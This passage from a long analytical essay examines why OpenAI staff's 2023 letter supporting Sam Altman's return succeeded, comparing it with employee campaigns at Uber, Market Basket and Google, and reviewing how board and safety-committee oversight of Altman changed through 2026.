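There is a little evidence about who was slow to sign. In a forum discussion, *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*, a commenter compared the published names with the author list of one OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Nine of the people listed were still at the company, and only five of them had signed when about 91 per cent of all staff had. If every employee had been equally likely to have signed by then, a group of nine would include four or more non-signers less than 1 per cent of the time.

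That calculation makes the result look stronger than it is. Commenters had reason to look for odd clusters but not to report ordinary ones, and nobody verified the count. Another 47 people signed by the end of the day, possibly including all of these four. The result is still a hint that opinion varied between teams more than the final figure suggests.

Mowshowitz wrote that a huge portion of the people who never signed the letter had left OpenAI within six months. At best, he thought, people who disagreed with the company's direction had felt unwelcome or had decided that their work was harmful. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had frozen them out, which would be reason to suspect that many others had signed to avoid the same treatment.

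But only about 23 people are involved, and we would expect people who refused to sign to leave more often than their colleagues even if nobody had mistreated them. Aschenbrenner lost his job in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Later retaliation would also have influenced the signers only if they had expected it. Testing Mowshowitz's suspicion properly would require comparing non-signers with signers who had similar views and jobs, and no such comparison exists.

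Preference falsification is also too blunt a description of people like Campbell. She did not misrepresent her preference between the two outcomes she thought possible, but she had no chance to express a view about any others. Because the letter offered only one remedy, it could hide a good deal of disagreement even if everyone who signed it was honest.

The models show that social pressure could have turned a committed minority into 97 per cent, but not that it did. Finding out would require the time of each signature, messages between employees and the people who asked them to sign, or an anonymous poll from that week. Interviews now would be less reliable, because people still at OpenAI have reason to remember signing out of loyalty, while those who have fallen out with Altman have reason to remember being pushed.

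Based on the named accounts and the first-day resignations, my best guess is that well over half the staff really supported Altman's return, given the alternatives they believed they had.

### Why the threat was believable

However people came to sign, the letter mattered only if the directors believed that the signers might leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Exit can undermine voice, because the people who would have complained most effectively may be the first to go. But managers are more likely to listen to people who could leave. Loyalty makes members slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

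OpenAI's employees used voice backed by a threat of exit. Whether such a threat is believable depends on a person's outside option, the best alternative they have if they leave.

Take an employee whose equity is worth $3 million if Altman returns and $1 million under a successor. These figures are invented, though Best of AI did put typical equity packages at $2 million over four years. Leaving forfeits the equity unless a new employer matches it at the full $3 million. If the directors refuse to reinstate Altman, the employee faces this choice:

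| Choice after a refusal | No employer matches the equity | An employer matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under a successor | $1 million | $1 million |
| Leave | $0 | $3 million |

Without the match, carrying out the threat costs the employee $1 million. The directors can work this out, so on money alone they should expect the employee to stay. With the match, leaving is worth $2 million more than staying, so the directors should take the threat seriously.

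Employees had only Microsoft's word, and some doubted it. Suppose an employee thinks the new employer will pay the $3 million with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Leaving is then worth 3*p* million dollars on average, so it beats staying under a successor whenever *p* is more than one third. At even odds, leaving is worth $1.5 million, half the $3 million the employee would get if Altman returned.

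An employee in this position would go to Microsoft if they had to, but would be very relieved not to. This partly reconciles the anonymous employees' claim that the threat was a bluff with the directors' decision to take it seriously. One employee told Business Insider that staff would have moved, but would probably have left Microsoft for an AI start-up at the first opportunity.

The $1 million figure also depends on colleagues staying. If most of them leave, equity in what remains of OpenAI might be worth only $200,000, and even a one-in-ten chance of a full match makes leaving the better choice. Each believable threat to leave therefore makes the others more believable, which gives people another reason to wait for one another and then move together.

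But some staff cared about more than money. Hirschman noticed that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by it. Parents who take their child out of a failing public school still have to live among people it educated badly. Moving to Microsoft or resigning would have solved very little for someone like Campbell, who worried about how anyone would build powerful AI, so she had a strong reason to want the threat to succeed but almost no reason to want to carry it out.

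### Who pays for the exit?

Altman was going to lead the team at Microsoft, and Microsoft was going to pay for it and wanted him back at OpenAI. The staff could therefore use their outside option only to support Altman.

Employees who want to remove a chief executive start from a much worse position. The chief executive is still inside the company and controls jobs, promotions and internal messages. An investor who backs the chief executive has no reason to fund a threat against that executive. The employees need a different sponsor, one that can hire hundreds of people at once, match their equity and supply enough computing power for them to continue their work. In November 2023, very few companies could do all of this.

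The obvious reply is that skilled AI staff always have job offers. Benioff's offer to match researchers' pay at Salesforce is good evidence for this, and Fortune reported that he extended it in a separate post to OpenAI employees on US visas whose status might be affected. If leading researchers had wanted to threaten Altman instead of the board, they could surely have found jobs elsewhere.

This reply is partly right. A dozen people who know how to train a frontier model can frighten any chief executive, and they don't need Microsoft's permission. But the offers supported a collective threat less than they seem to, because Benioff was recruiting researchers who had already resigned, whereas employees could keep their jobs and bargain with Microsoft's assurance as a fallback.

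Rival employers also pull staff in different directions, and people who leave for five different competitors can no longer demand anything of the company. According to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian account of Forbes's reporting, Murati testified that rallying staff around two of OpenAI's big partners, Microsoft and Salesforce, became a key part of her plan to prevent this and hold the company together. She saw the many other offers as a danger to the campaign.

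A competitor's interests also differ from Microsoft's. Microsoft already had a stake in OpenAI and preferred to see the staff win and stay, while a competitor would gain most if they left, whether or not the chief executive gave in. A competitor might gladly pay for an exodus, but it would be a poor partner for staff who hoped never to carry out their threat. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and built a strong company, but their departure did not remove Altman.

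Employees who wanted to restrain Altman had one other option in 2023: taking their complaints to directors who could dismiss him. Murati and Sutskever did so, and it worked for a few days. The staff letter then helped remove most of the directors who had listened to them.

Staff can still sometimes win smaller arguments with their leaders just by speaking up. In spring 2026, OpenAI employees complained about the company's links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited funds) to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed the head of global affairs about the links at a tense meeting in May (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026),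 which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the staff with making Brockman retreat.

That happened without any employer having to offer anyone a job. But the employees were asking for much less than the removal of a chief executive. Transformer doubted that they had received a full answer, because one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

Voice also depends on people feeling safe enough to use it. Later in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and it gives only limited support to Toner's account of 2023, since the three said they had been able to disagree openly before the firings. But an employee who read their letter and was thinking of criticising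 management would have to consider where they would work if it went badly, which the signers of November 2023 mostly did not have to do.

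## Comparison cases: other staff campaigns for and against company leaders

If OpenAI's staff won because Microsoft was ready to hire them, campaigns without such a backer should usually fail. A few other campaigns give a rough test of this. At Uber and the supermarket chain Market Basket, staff wanted a removed chief executive back, as OpenAI's staff did. At Google, OpenAI and other AI companies, staff and former staff have pressed managers who were still in charge.

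### Uber, 2017

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded it, according to *Nobody Cares About Uber More* (Jenkins, 2017). Within days, more than 1,100 employees had signed a letter asking the board to bring him back. They signed by logging into a shared document with their company accounts, according to The Next Web's *What culture problem?* (2017), so the count is probably accurate. The signatories made up about 7 per cent of Uber's staff, which numbered about 15,000 according to Techamper's *Some Uber employees are circulating a petition to get Travis Kalanick reinstated* (2017), a repost of an article from The Verge.

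The signatories asked for Kalanick's return "in an operational role", not necessarily his old one. Press accounts mention no threat to resign. Some colleagues were openly hostile. One told a reporter that Kalanick had known about the company's cultural problems and ignored them, and answered "hell no" when asked about signing, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Employees Are Circulating A Petition To Reinstate Travis Kalanick*. Uber appointed Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive that August, and Kalanick never ran the company again.

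Uber's 7 per cent is hard to compare directly with OpenAI's 97 per cent because the employees were in such different positions. No company had offered to hire Uber's staff. Uber's investors had pushed Kalanick out, whereas OpenAI's were fighting for Altman. Kalanick had also publicly accepted "the investors' request to step aside", according to BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*, while Altman spent his weekend negotiating to return. Uber employees who wanted Kalanick back therefore had little reason to think signing would achieve anything.

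### Market Basket, 2014

The closest precedent for OpenAI is Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain in New England. It had 71 stores and 25,000 employees, according to *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (Kochan, 2014). Two branches of the Demoulas family had been fighting over the chain for years. In June 2014, a board controlled by Arthur S. Demoulas fired his cousin, Arthur T. Demoulas, as chief executive, along with several senior managers.

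Warehouse workers and truck drivers led a walkout that emptied the shelves, Springer reported in Supermarket News. Employees also asked customers to shop elsewhere. Customers did, and the stores were nearly empty for over a month, until the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire stepped in to mediate, according to GBH (2014). After six weeks Arthur T. agreed to buy the other side's 50.5 per cent of the company for about $1.5 billion. The investment firm Blackstone put up more than $500 million of that, Fortune (2014) reported.

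Reports differ on how many people stopped work. Fortune wrote of "hundreds", while The Christian Science Monitor's *Market Basket sold to ousted CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* described a standoff involving "thousands". If "hundreds" is right, the strikers were less than 4 per cent of the workforce. Their jobs mattered more than their number, because a supermarket cannot trade without deliveries. OpenAI similarly depended on the small group of researchers who knew how to train its models.

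The Market Basket strikers took a much larger risk than OpenAI's staff did. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), an MIT Sloan teaching case, opens with Rosie Hagopian, who had worked at the company for 41 years and had just gone six weeks without work or pay. A supervisor said that if this had been a poker game, "we just went all in". No rival chain had promised to match their wages. But the strikers had already carried out their threat, so they did not need the directors to believe it.

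Managers were heavily involved here too. Kochan, who was sympathetic to the campaign, described executives and store managers standing outside the shops with clerks and warehouse workers. The executives' part in OpenAI's staff letter was therefore not unusual. Campaigns like these may even almost require managers, who know whom to call and can reach the whole workforce quickly.

The dispute ended, though, when Arthur T.'s side of the family and its backers bought the rival family's shares. The workers had put pressure on the rival family to sell, since each week of empty stores presumably made its shares worth less and a sale more attractive.

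Nobody could have bought out OpenAI's directors, because their control did not come from shares. Microsoft could use its money to influence the outcome only by offering the staff jobs, which made employees more important at OpenAI than at a company where a rich investor could buy control.

### Market Basket, 2025

Arthur T. and his sisters bought the shares together in 2014, GBH reported. In 2025 three of the sisters controlled 60 per cent of the company, which left him in the minority again.

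On 28 May 2025 Market Basket's board put CEO Arthur T. Demoulas and five other employees, including his daughter and son, on paid leave. The board's executive committee alleged that he and others had been preparing a work stoppage "as improper retaliation" for the board's directives, according to WBUR's *Market Basket board places CEO Arthur T. Demoulas and 5 others* (2025). His spokesperson called the investigation "a farcical cover for a hostile takeover" and said that under his leadership the company had paid off the $1.6 billion of debt from the 2014 purchase, according to The Reading Post's *Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas Ousted by Board* (2025).

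Two weeks later, two headquarters employees who supported him said the office had become confusing and stressful (Chesto, 2025, *What's happening inside Market Basket?*). One found it more hostile than in 2014. The board said it was business as usual.

After mediation failed, Market Basket's directors voted unanimously on 9 September to fire Arthur T. Demoulas, according to NHPR's *Market Basket board fires CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* (2025). They told a court that his "autocratic" style had forced their decision. The chain had about 30,000 employees and 90 stores, and many of the staff still revered him, Valley News (2025) reported, but no walkout on the scale of 2014 appears to have followed. At the start of October he was asking a Delaware court for his job back and denying that he had planned a work stoppage, according to WBUR (2025).

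This is as near to a controlled comparison as these cases offer, since the leader and the company were the same and many of the staff presumably were too. At least three things had changed:

- The board suspended Demoulas and the people it suspected of organising with him before any stoppage could begin, and then took more than three months to fire him.
- It replaced him with a trusted insider. Don Mulligan, the interim chief executive, had been at the company for 42 years, 26 of them as chief financial officer, according to Produce Market Guide.
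- The majority owners showed no sign of wanting to sell. A strike could still have cost them money, but it was less likely to end in a purchase.

OpenAI's directors did almost the reverse. They left Altman's allies in charge of the staff, gave one sentence of explanation, and within two days replaced an insider with a stranger. Some of the employees' strength in November 2023 therefore came from the board's mistakes, and a more careful board might have faced a weaker revolt. (Market Basket's directors had the advantage of having seen the first one.)

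The 2025 allegation is unproven, but it shows that a board can believe a chief executive might arrange a staff revolt to keep his job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

The clearest win against serving managers came at OpenAI itself, six months after Altman's return. The dispute was over exit agreements that let departing employees keep their vested equity (the part they had already earned) only if they stayed silent. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the agreement in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a passage in which she wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

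Altman apologised that Saturday and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job. The following Wednesday he, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered employees' questions about the agreements at a weekly meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Gizmodo reported that on the same day Vox published documents suggesting that senior executives had signed off on the terms. This made Altman's claim that he hadn't known about the terms harder to believe. On Thursday OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would. It also released them from their promises of silence, unless the promise was mutual, according to NBC Los Angeles.

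OpenAI gave way in about a week, and nobody is known to have threatened a walkout. No one published a count of the employees who complained. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says only that employees had been raising concerns since Vox's first report. The press and whoever leaked the documents deserve much of the credit for OpenAI's change of course.

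The concession also required little of OpenAI, which said it had never carried out its threat to take anyone's vested equity. Keeping the threat would have angered nearly all employees, since they owned equity and might one day leave. The company was already losing well-known safety researchers that month and had good reason to avoid another grievance.

### The right to warn, and a brief from former staff

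On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks in agreements, to stop using people's equity to punish it, and to support a culture of open criticism.

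Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The article complained that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The Hill reported that six stayed anonymous. The signatories made no threats, and most could not have threatened to stop work because they had already left.

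OpenAI had conceded much of the letter's first demand twelve days before the signatories published it. It is harder to say what else they achieved. Such a letter can help later whistleblowers or lawmakers without prompting any company announcement, so it would be premature to call it a failure.

Former employees had even less leverage when a group of them filed a court brief in April 2025 supporting Musk's objection to OpenAI's planned restructuring. They argued that control by the nonprofit was essential to the mission. The next month OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all, crediting conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal power over the plan. The brief may have helped, but the former employees could not have forced the change.

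### The dispute over military use

In 2018, Google employees campaigned successfully against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the campaign ended Google's involvement without stopping the project.

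The issue came back in early 2026. Anthropic wanted to prevent the US military from using its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk".

During the dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to keep to the same two limits. The organisers worked for neither company, and about half the signatories stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

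Most signatories worked at Google. Engadget reported that almost 400 did when the total was just over 450. A later article on a minor website, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, gave 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI as of 28 February. Those 93 would be 2 per cent of the roughly 4,500 people OpenAI employed that March, while the Google signatories were less than 1 per cent of its well over 100,000 employees.

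More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, went further and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They were openly helping a competitor of their employers, though they were opposing the government.

Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI signed its own agreement, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. This was a partial success, but because customers were also boycotting, it is impossible to tell how much the staff contributed.

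Google conceded less. When news leaked that it was about to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Under its contract, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to comply.

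A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven gave two reasons why staff won in 2018 but lost in 2026. She said layoffs had made tech workers easier to replace, and that after Maven Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new deal.

Giving in to staff had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it risked losing one contract. In 2026 its managers had just watched the government punish Anthropic for refusing the same terms, and most of their competitors had accepted them, so even a well-organised staff might have lost.

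At both Google and Market Basket, staff won the first confrontation but did much worse in the second, after those in charge had seen a revolt. Two companies are a small sample, but they are a reason not to assume that employees could repeat what they did at OpenAI in 2023.

### Pacing the Frontier, 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

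The workers wanted the option of slowing down later, with a neutral party to check that everyone complied, because they thought no company could safely slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to do anything immediately. The policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, said they were not seeking a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

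Company leaders could therefore sign too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned from OpenAI in protest on the day of Altman's dismissal and was now its chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world might one day "need to pace the rate of AI advancement", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Two days after the launch, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a similar remark by Altman.

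*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of names that a GitHub user saved on the first day, lists 533 signatories who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. OpenAI's 330 would be about 7 per cent of its March headcount, or somewhat less if the company had grown since.

The copy also lists 267 anonymous signatories, or 24 per cent. About half of those who signed the military letter and six of the thirteen "right to warn" signatories withheld their names. The gap is consistent with people feeling safer signing when their bosses already have, but it could also have other causes. For instance, the military letter touched on a dispute in which the government was punishing a company, and some signatories may have feared the government more than their managers.

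The petition's many signatories did not fully agree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred planning to panicking, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed and Rep. Josh Gottheimer had announced his support, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

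The statement is weak evidence about employee leverage, because nobody in charge had to be persuaded. It shows that staff and executives can lobby together for outside limits on all of them, but not what the staff could do if their executives changed their minds.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Staff involved | Demand | Outside option | Allies with money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
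| OpenAI, 2023 | 747 of 770 (97%) | Reinstate Altman; directors resign | Jobs at Microsoft | Microsoft and other investors | Altman returned; three of four directors left |
| Uber, 2017 | 1,100 of 15,000 (7%) | Bring Kalanick back | No collective offer known | None known; five shareholders had opposed him | He did not return |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Hundreds or thousands of 25,000 | Reinstate Arthur T. Demoulas | None comparable; staff went unpaid | His family and Blackstone | He returned and bought control with his sisters |
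| Market Basket, 2025 | No mass walkout known, of 30,000 | Supporters wanted him back | None known | None known; owners of 60% opposed him | Board fired him; he went to court |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands signed; several resigned | End the contract | Individual jobs elsewhere | None known | Google did not renew |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Not counted | Stop threatening vested equity | Individual jobs elsewhere | None known | OpenAI withdrew the threat |
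| Right to warn, 2024 | 13 current and former staff | Protect people who criticise | Most had already left | None known | Unclear beyond OpenAI's earlier concession |
| Former OpenAI staff's brief, 2025 | Former staff only | Keep nonprofit control | Already left | Musk was on the same side in court | OpenAI kept nonprofit control; cause disputed |
| OpenAI and military use, 2026 | 93 in late February (about 2%) | Refuse two military uses | Individual jobs elsewhere | None; customers boycotted | Deal signed, then partly reopened |
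| Google and military use, 2026 | About 1,000 (under 1%) | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Individual jobs elsewhere | None known | Google kept the deal |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,134 at launch, at several companies | US support for tools to slow AI | None needed | The companies themselves | OpenAI and Anthropic's leaders endorsed it |

### Direction, exit or money?

These cases do not clearly support the idea that staff win when they support a leader and lose when they oppose one. Only two of the four campaigns for a removed chief executive succeeded, and employees won against serving managers over Maven and the exit agreements. Uber fits the idea worst, because its staff asked for their founder back and got nothing.

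Whether staff campaign for or against leaders may still matter for larger demands. Every win against managers in the table concerned a contract or a rule. None of these campaigns tried to remove a sitting chief executive, so the table cannot show whether staff could do it.

A believable threat to leave explains the outcomes somewhat better. OpenAI's staff had a credible place to go, Uber's staff made no known threat to leave, and Market Basket's workers had already stopped working in 2014. The 2026 letters suggest that individual job offers are not enough to create such a threat. DeepMind's researchers are highly employable, and Anthropic had just refused the terms the researchers objected to, but they did not threaten to leave together. The explanation fits the exit-agreements dispute worst, because OpenAI gave way without any known threat of a walkout.

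Having a rich ally could explain why two of the four campaigns over a removed chief executive succeeded and two failed. Altman and Arthur T. Demoulas had wealthy backers when they won, while Kalanick in 2017 and Demoulas in 2025 faced owners who wanted them gone. The Maven campaign fits this explanation worst, because Google's employees won without an investor or another company paying for it.

In the disputes over Maven and the exit agreements, managers could concede and keep their jobs. Reinstating a chief executive is much harder for a board, because the directors have to admit a mistake and may lose their own seats. Open protest can probably win a concession that does little harm to those in charge, but to win a more damaging one, somebody has to make refusal even worse for them. Microsoft did that at OpenAI by offering jobs to the staff. At Market Basket the strikers did it themselves,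 and a buyout then gave the owners a way out.

Four cases are too few to show that money explains the results. A factor that has nothing to do with the result, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would still match all four results one time in sixteen. With three such factors to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18 per cent. Money is also not the only possible explanation. OpenAI and Uber also differed in the share of staff involved, and Market Basket had a mass stoppage in 2014 but not in 2025.

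The selection of cases is also biased, because newspapers cover revolts that are large, strange or successful, and a petition that 30 people sign and a manager ignores usually goes unrecorded. The true success rate of staff campaigns is therefore probably lower than the table suggests, although quiet wins that never needed a petition are missing too. Truck drivers in 2014 and AI researchers in 2026 worked in very different labour markets. The later cases are also not independent of the earlier ones, since everyone at OpenAI after 2023, including managers, knew what the staff had achieved that year.

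## The later record: who has overseen the chief executive since

If the revolt strengthened Altman, the people overseeing him should have had less power over him afterwards. Formally, he faced more oversight by late 2026 than in 2023. OpenAI had a safety committee that could stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had obtained written commitments about who controls the company. But nobody appears to have publicly used these powers against Altman's wishes, and the procedure for dismissing him had become more complicated.

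### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The lawyers examined the complaints about management and governance that had reached the old directors, and other issues they found themselves.

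WilmerHale found that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman and had stayed within it, and that the board's public statement of 17 November gave its reasons accurately. It criticised the directors for acting in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

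WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. This leaves open whether they had good grounds to. The finding about discretion doesn't settle that either, because OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without cause. Both findings would be true whether a chief executive had repeatedly misled his directors or merely annoyed them. The summary gives no conclusion on any particular incident, such as the startup fund.

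WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Yet four of the six incidents that McCauley later confirmed under oath involved safety, mostly reviews of GPT-4 models. The two accounts can both be true if the directors worried less about GPT-4 being dangerous than about Altman misinforming them about how OpenAI had checked it. Still, the summary gives no indication that safety reviews played a part.

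Accounts differ on how the lawyers delivered their findings. OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site, wrote that they submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish. In its summary, OpenAI mentioned only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". If the findings were mostly oral, the other directors had to rely heavily on what Taylor and Summers told them. D'Angelo was the only other director until three more joined on the day the board endorsed Altman, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much of the evidence any of them saw. A director who knows the findings only through a colleague cannot easily consult them when a similar complaint comes up.

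Taylor and Summers were not neutral about whether Altman should stay, because they had joined the board on terms that included his return and removing him would have restarted the crisis. But if they had only wanted to clear him, they probably would not have published the finding that the old board's statement was accurate. Taylor also told reporters that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith".

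### The board after March 2024

Altman regained his board seat on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the end of the review, but Brockman did not get his back. Three new directors also joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. With Altman, D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor, they made a board of seven.

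A simple majority of the nonprofit board could apparently still remove the chief executive. If Altman and Brockman would always have voted to keep Altman, the others needed these numbers:

| Date | Directors | Votes needed | Other directors available | Share of them needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 | All |
| 29 November 2023 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Two-thirds |
| 8 March 2024 | 7 | 4 | 6 | Two-thirds |

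On this count, dismissing Altman was easier in March 2024 than before the revolt. In practice, four people had to agree without him finding out, which Sutskever had considered the main difficulty in 2023.

The count also doesn't show whether the directors would have wanted to act. Of the seven, only D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the crisis, and Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann. Simo later went to work for Altman as chief executive of applications, a post she left in July 2026 because of illness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Most boards include people the chief executive knows and likes, so these links don't prove that the directors were unwilling to challenge him.

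Some other changes helped oversight. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in July 2024, after about eight months. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gives staff a safer way to raise concerns than Sutskever's disappearing email, though it is useful only if the directors are willing to act on the reports.

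### Departures and the safety committee

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI effectively disbanded it after Leike's resignation, according to an agency report published by TechCentral, *OpenAI's new safety board includes CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

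Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He said he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point", Fortune (2024) reported. The disagreement may well have begun before Altman's dismissal.

Sutskever made no complaint. In his farewell post he said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him, and that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under leaders including Altman. The post is weak evidence of his reasons, because he had written a memo against Altman and the exit agreements still discouraged criticism. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He denied that he was leaving because OpenAI had failed to support such research.

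The revolt may have contributed to these departures by removing directors who had listened to complaints about Altman. But OpenAI was also changing from a research lab into a product company, and some of its safety researchers would probably have left under any board. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic had left years before the revolt. The revolt explains Sutskever's departure better than the others, since it is hard to see how he could have kept working comfortably for a man he had tried to dismiss.

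Within weeks of Leike's exit, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI, the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board. Its four members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own company's safety work.

That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Fortune (2024) suggested that OpenAI had removed Altman from the committee to answer concerns about conflicts of interest. Kolter's arrival also addressed one of the old directors' complaints, that Altman had been slow to add a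 safety expert to the board.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. Jennings had an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI had also cited its talks with the two attorneys general when it announced the change.

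The original plan is the strongest evidence that oversight was weakening, because OpenAI proposed, presumably with the nonprofit board's support, to end that board's control of the company. State officials prevented this. Aprill and colleagues had expected little of Delaware, but the state spent a year on its review and hired its own financial adviser.

In October 2025 the for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the equity and Microsoft about 27 per cent. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported testimony that the for-profit had generated value in the $200 billion range for the nonprofit. That would be roughly a quarter of the company's $852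 billion valuation in 2026.

The foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI and the conditions that Jennings set contain several further protections:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
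- The safety committee stays with the foundation and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see its papers.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

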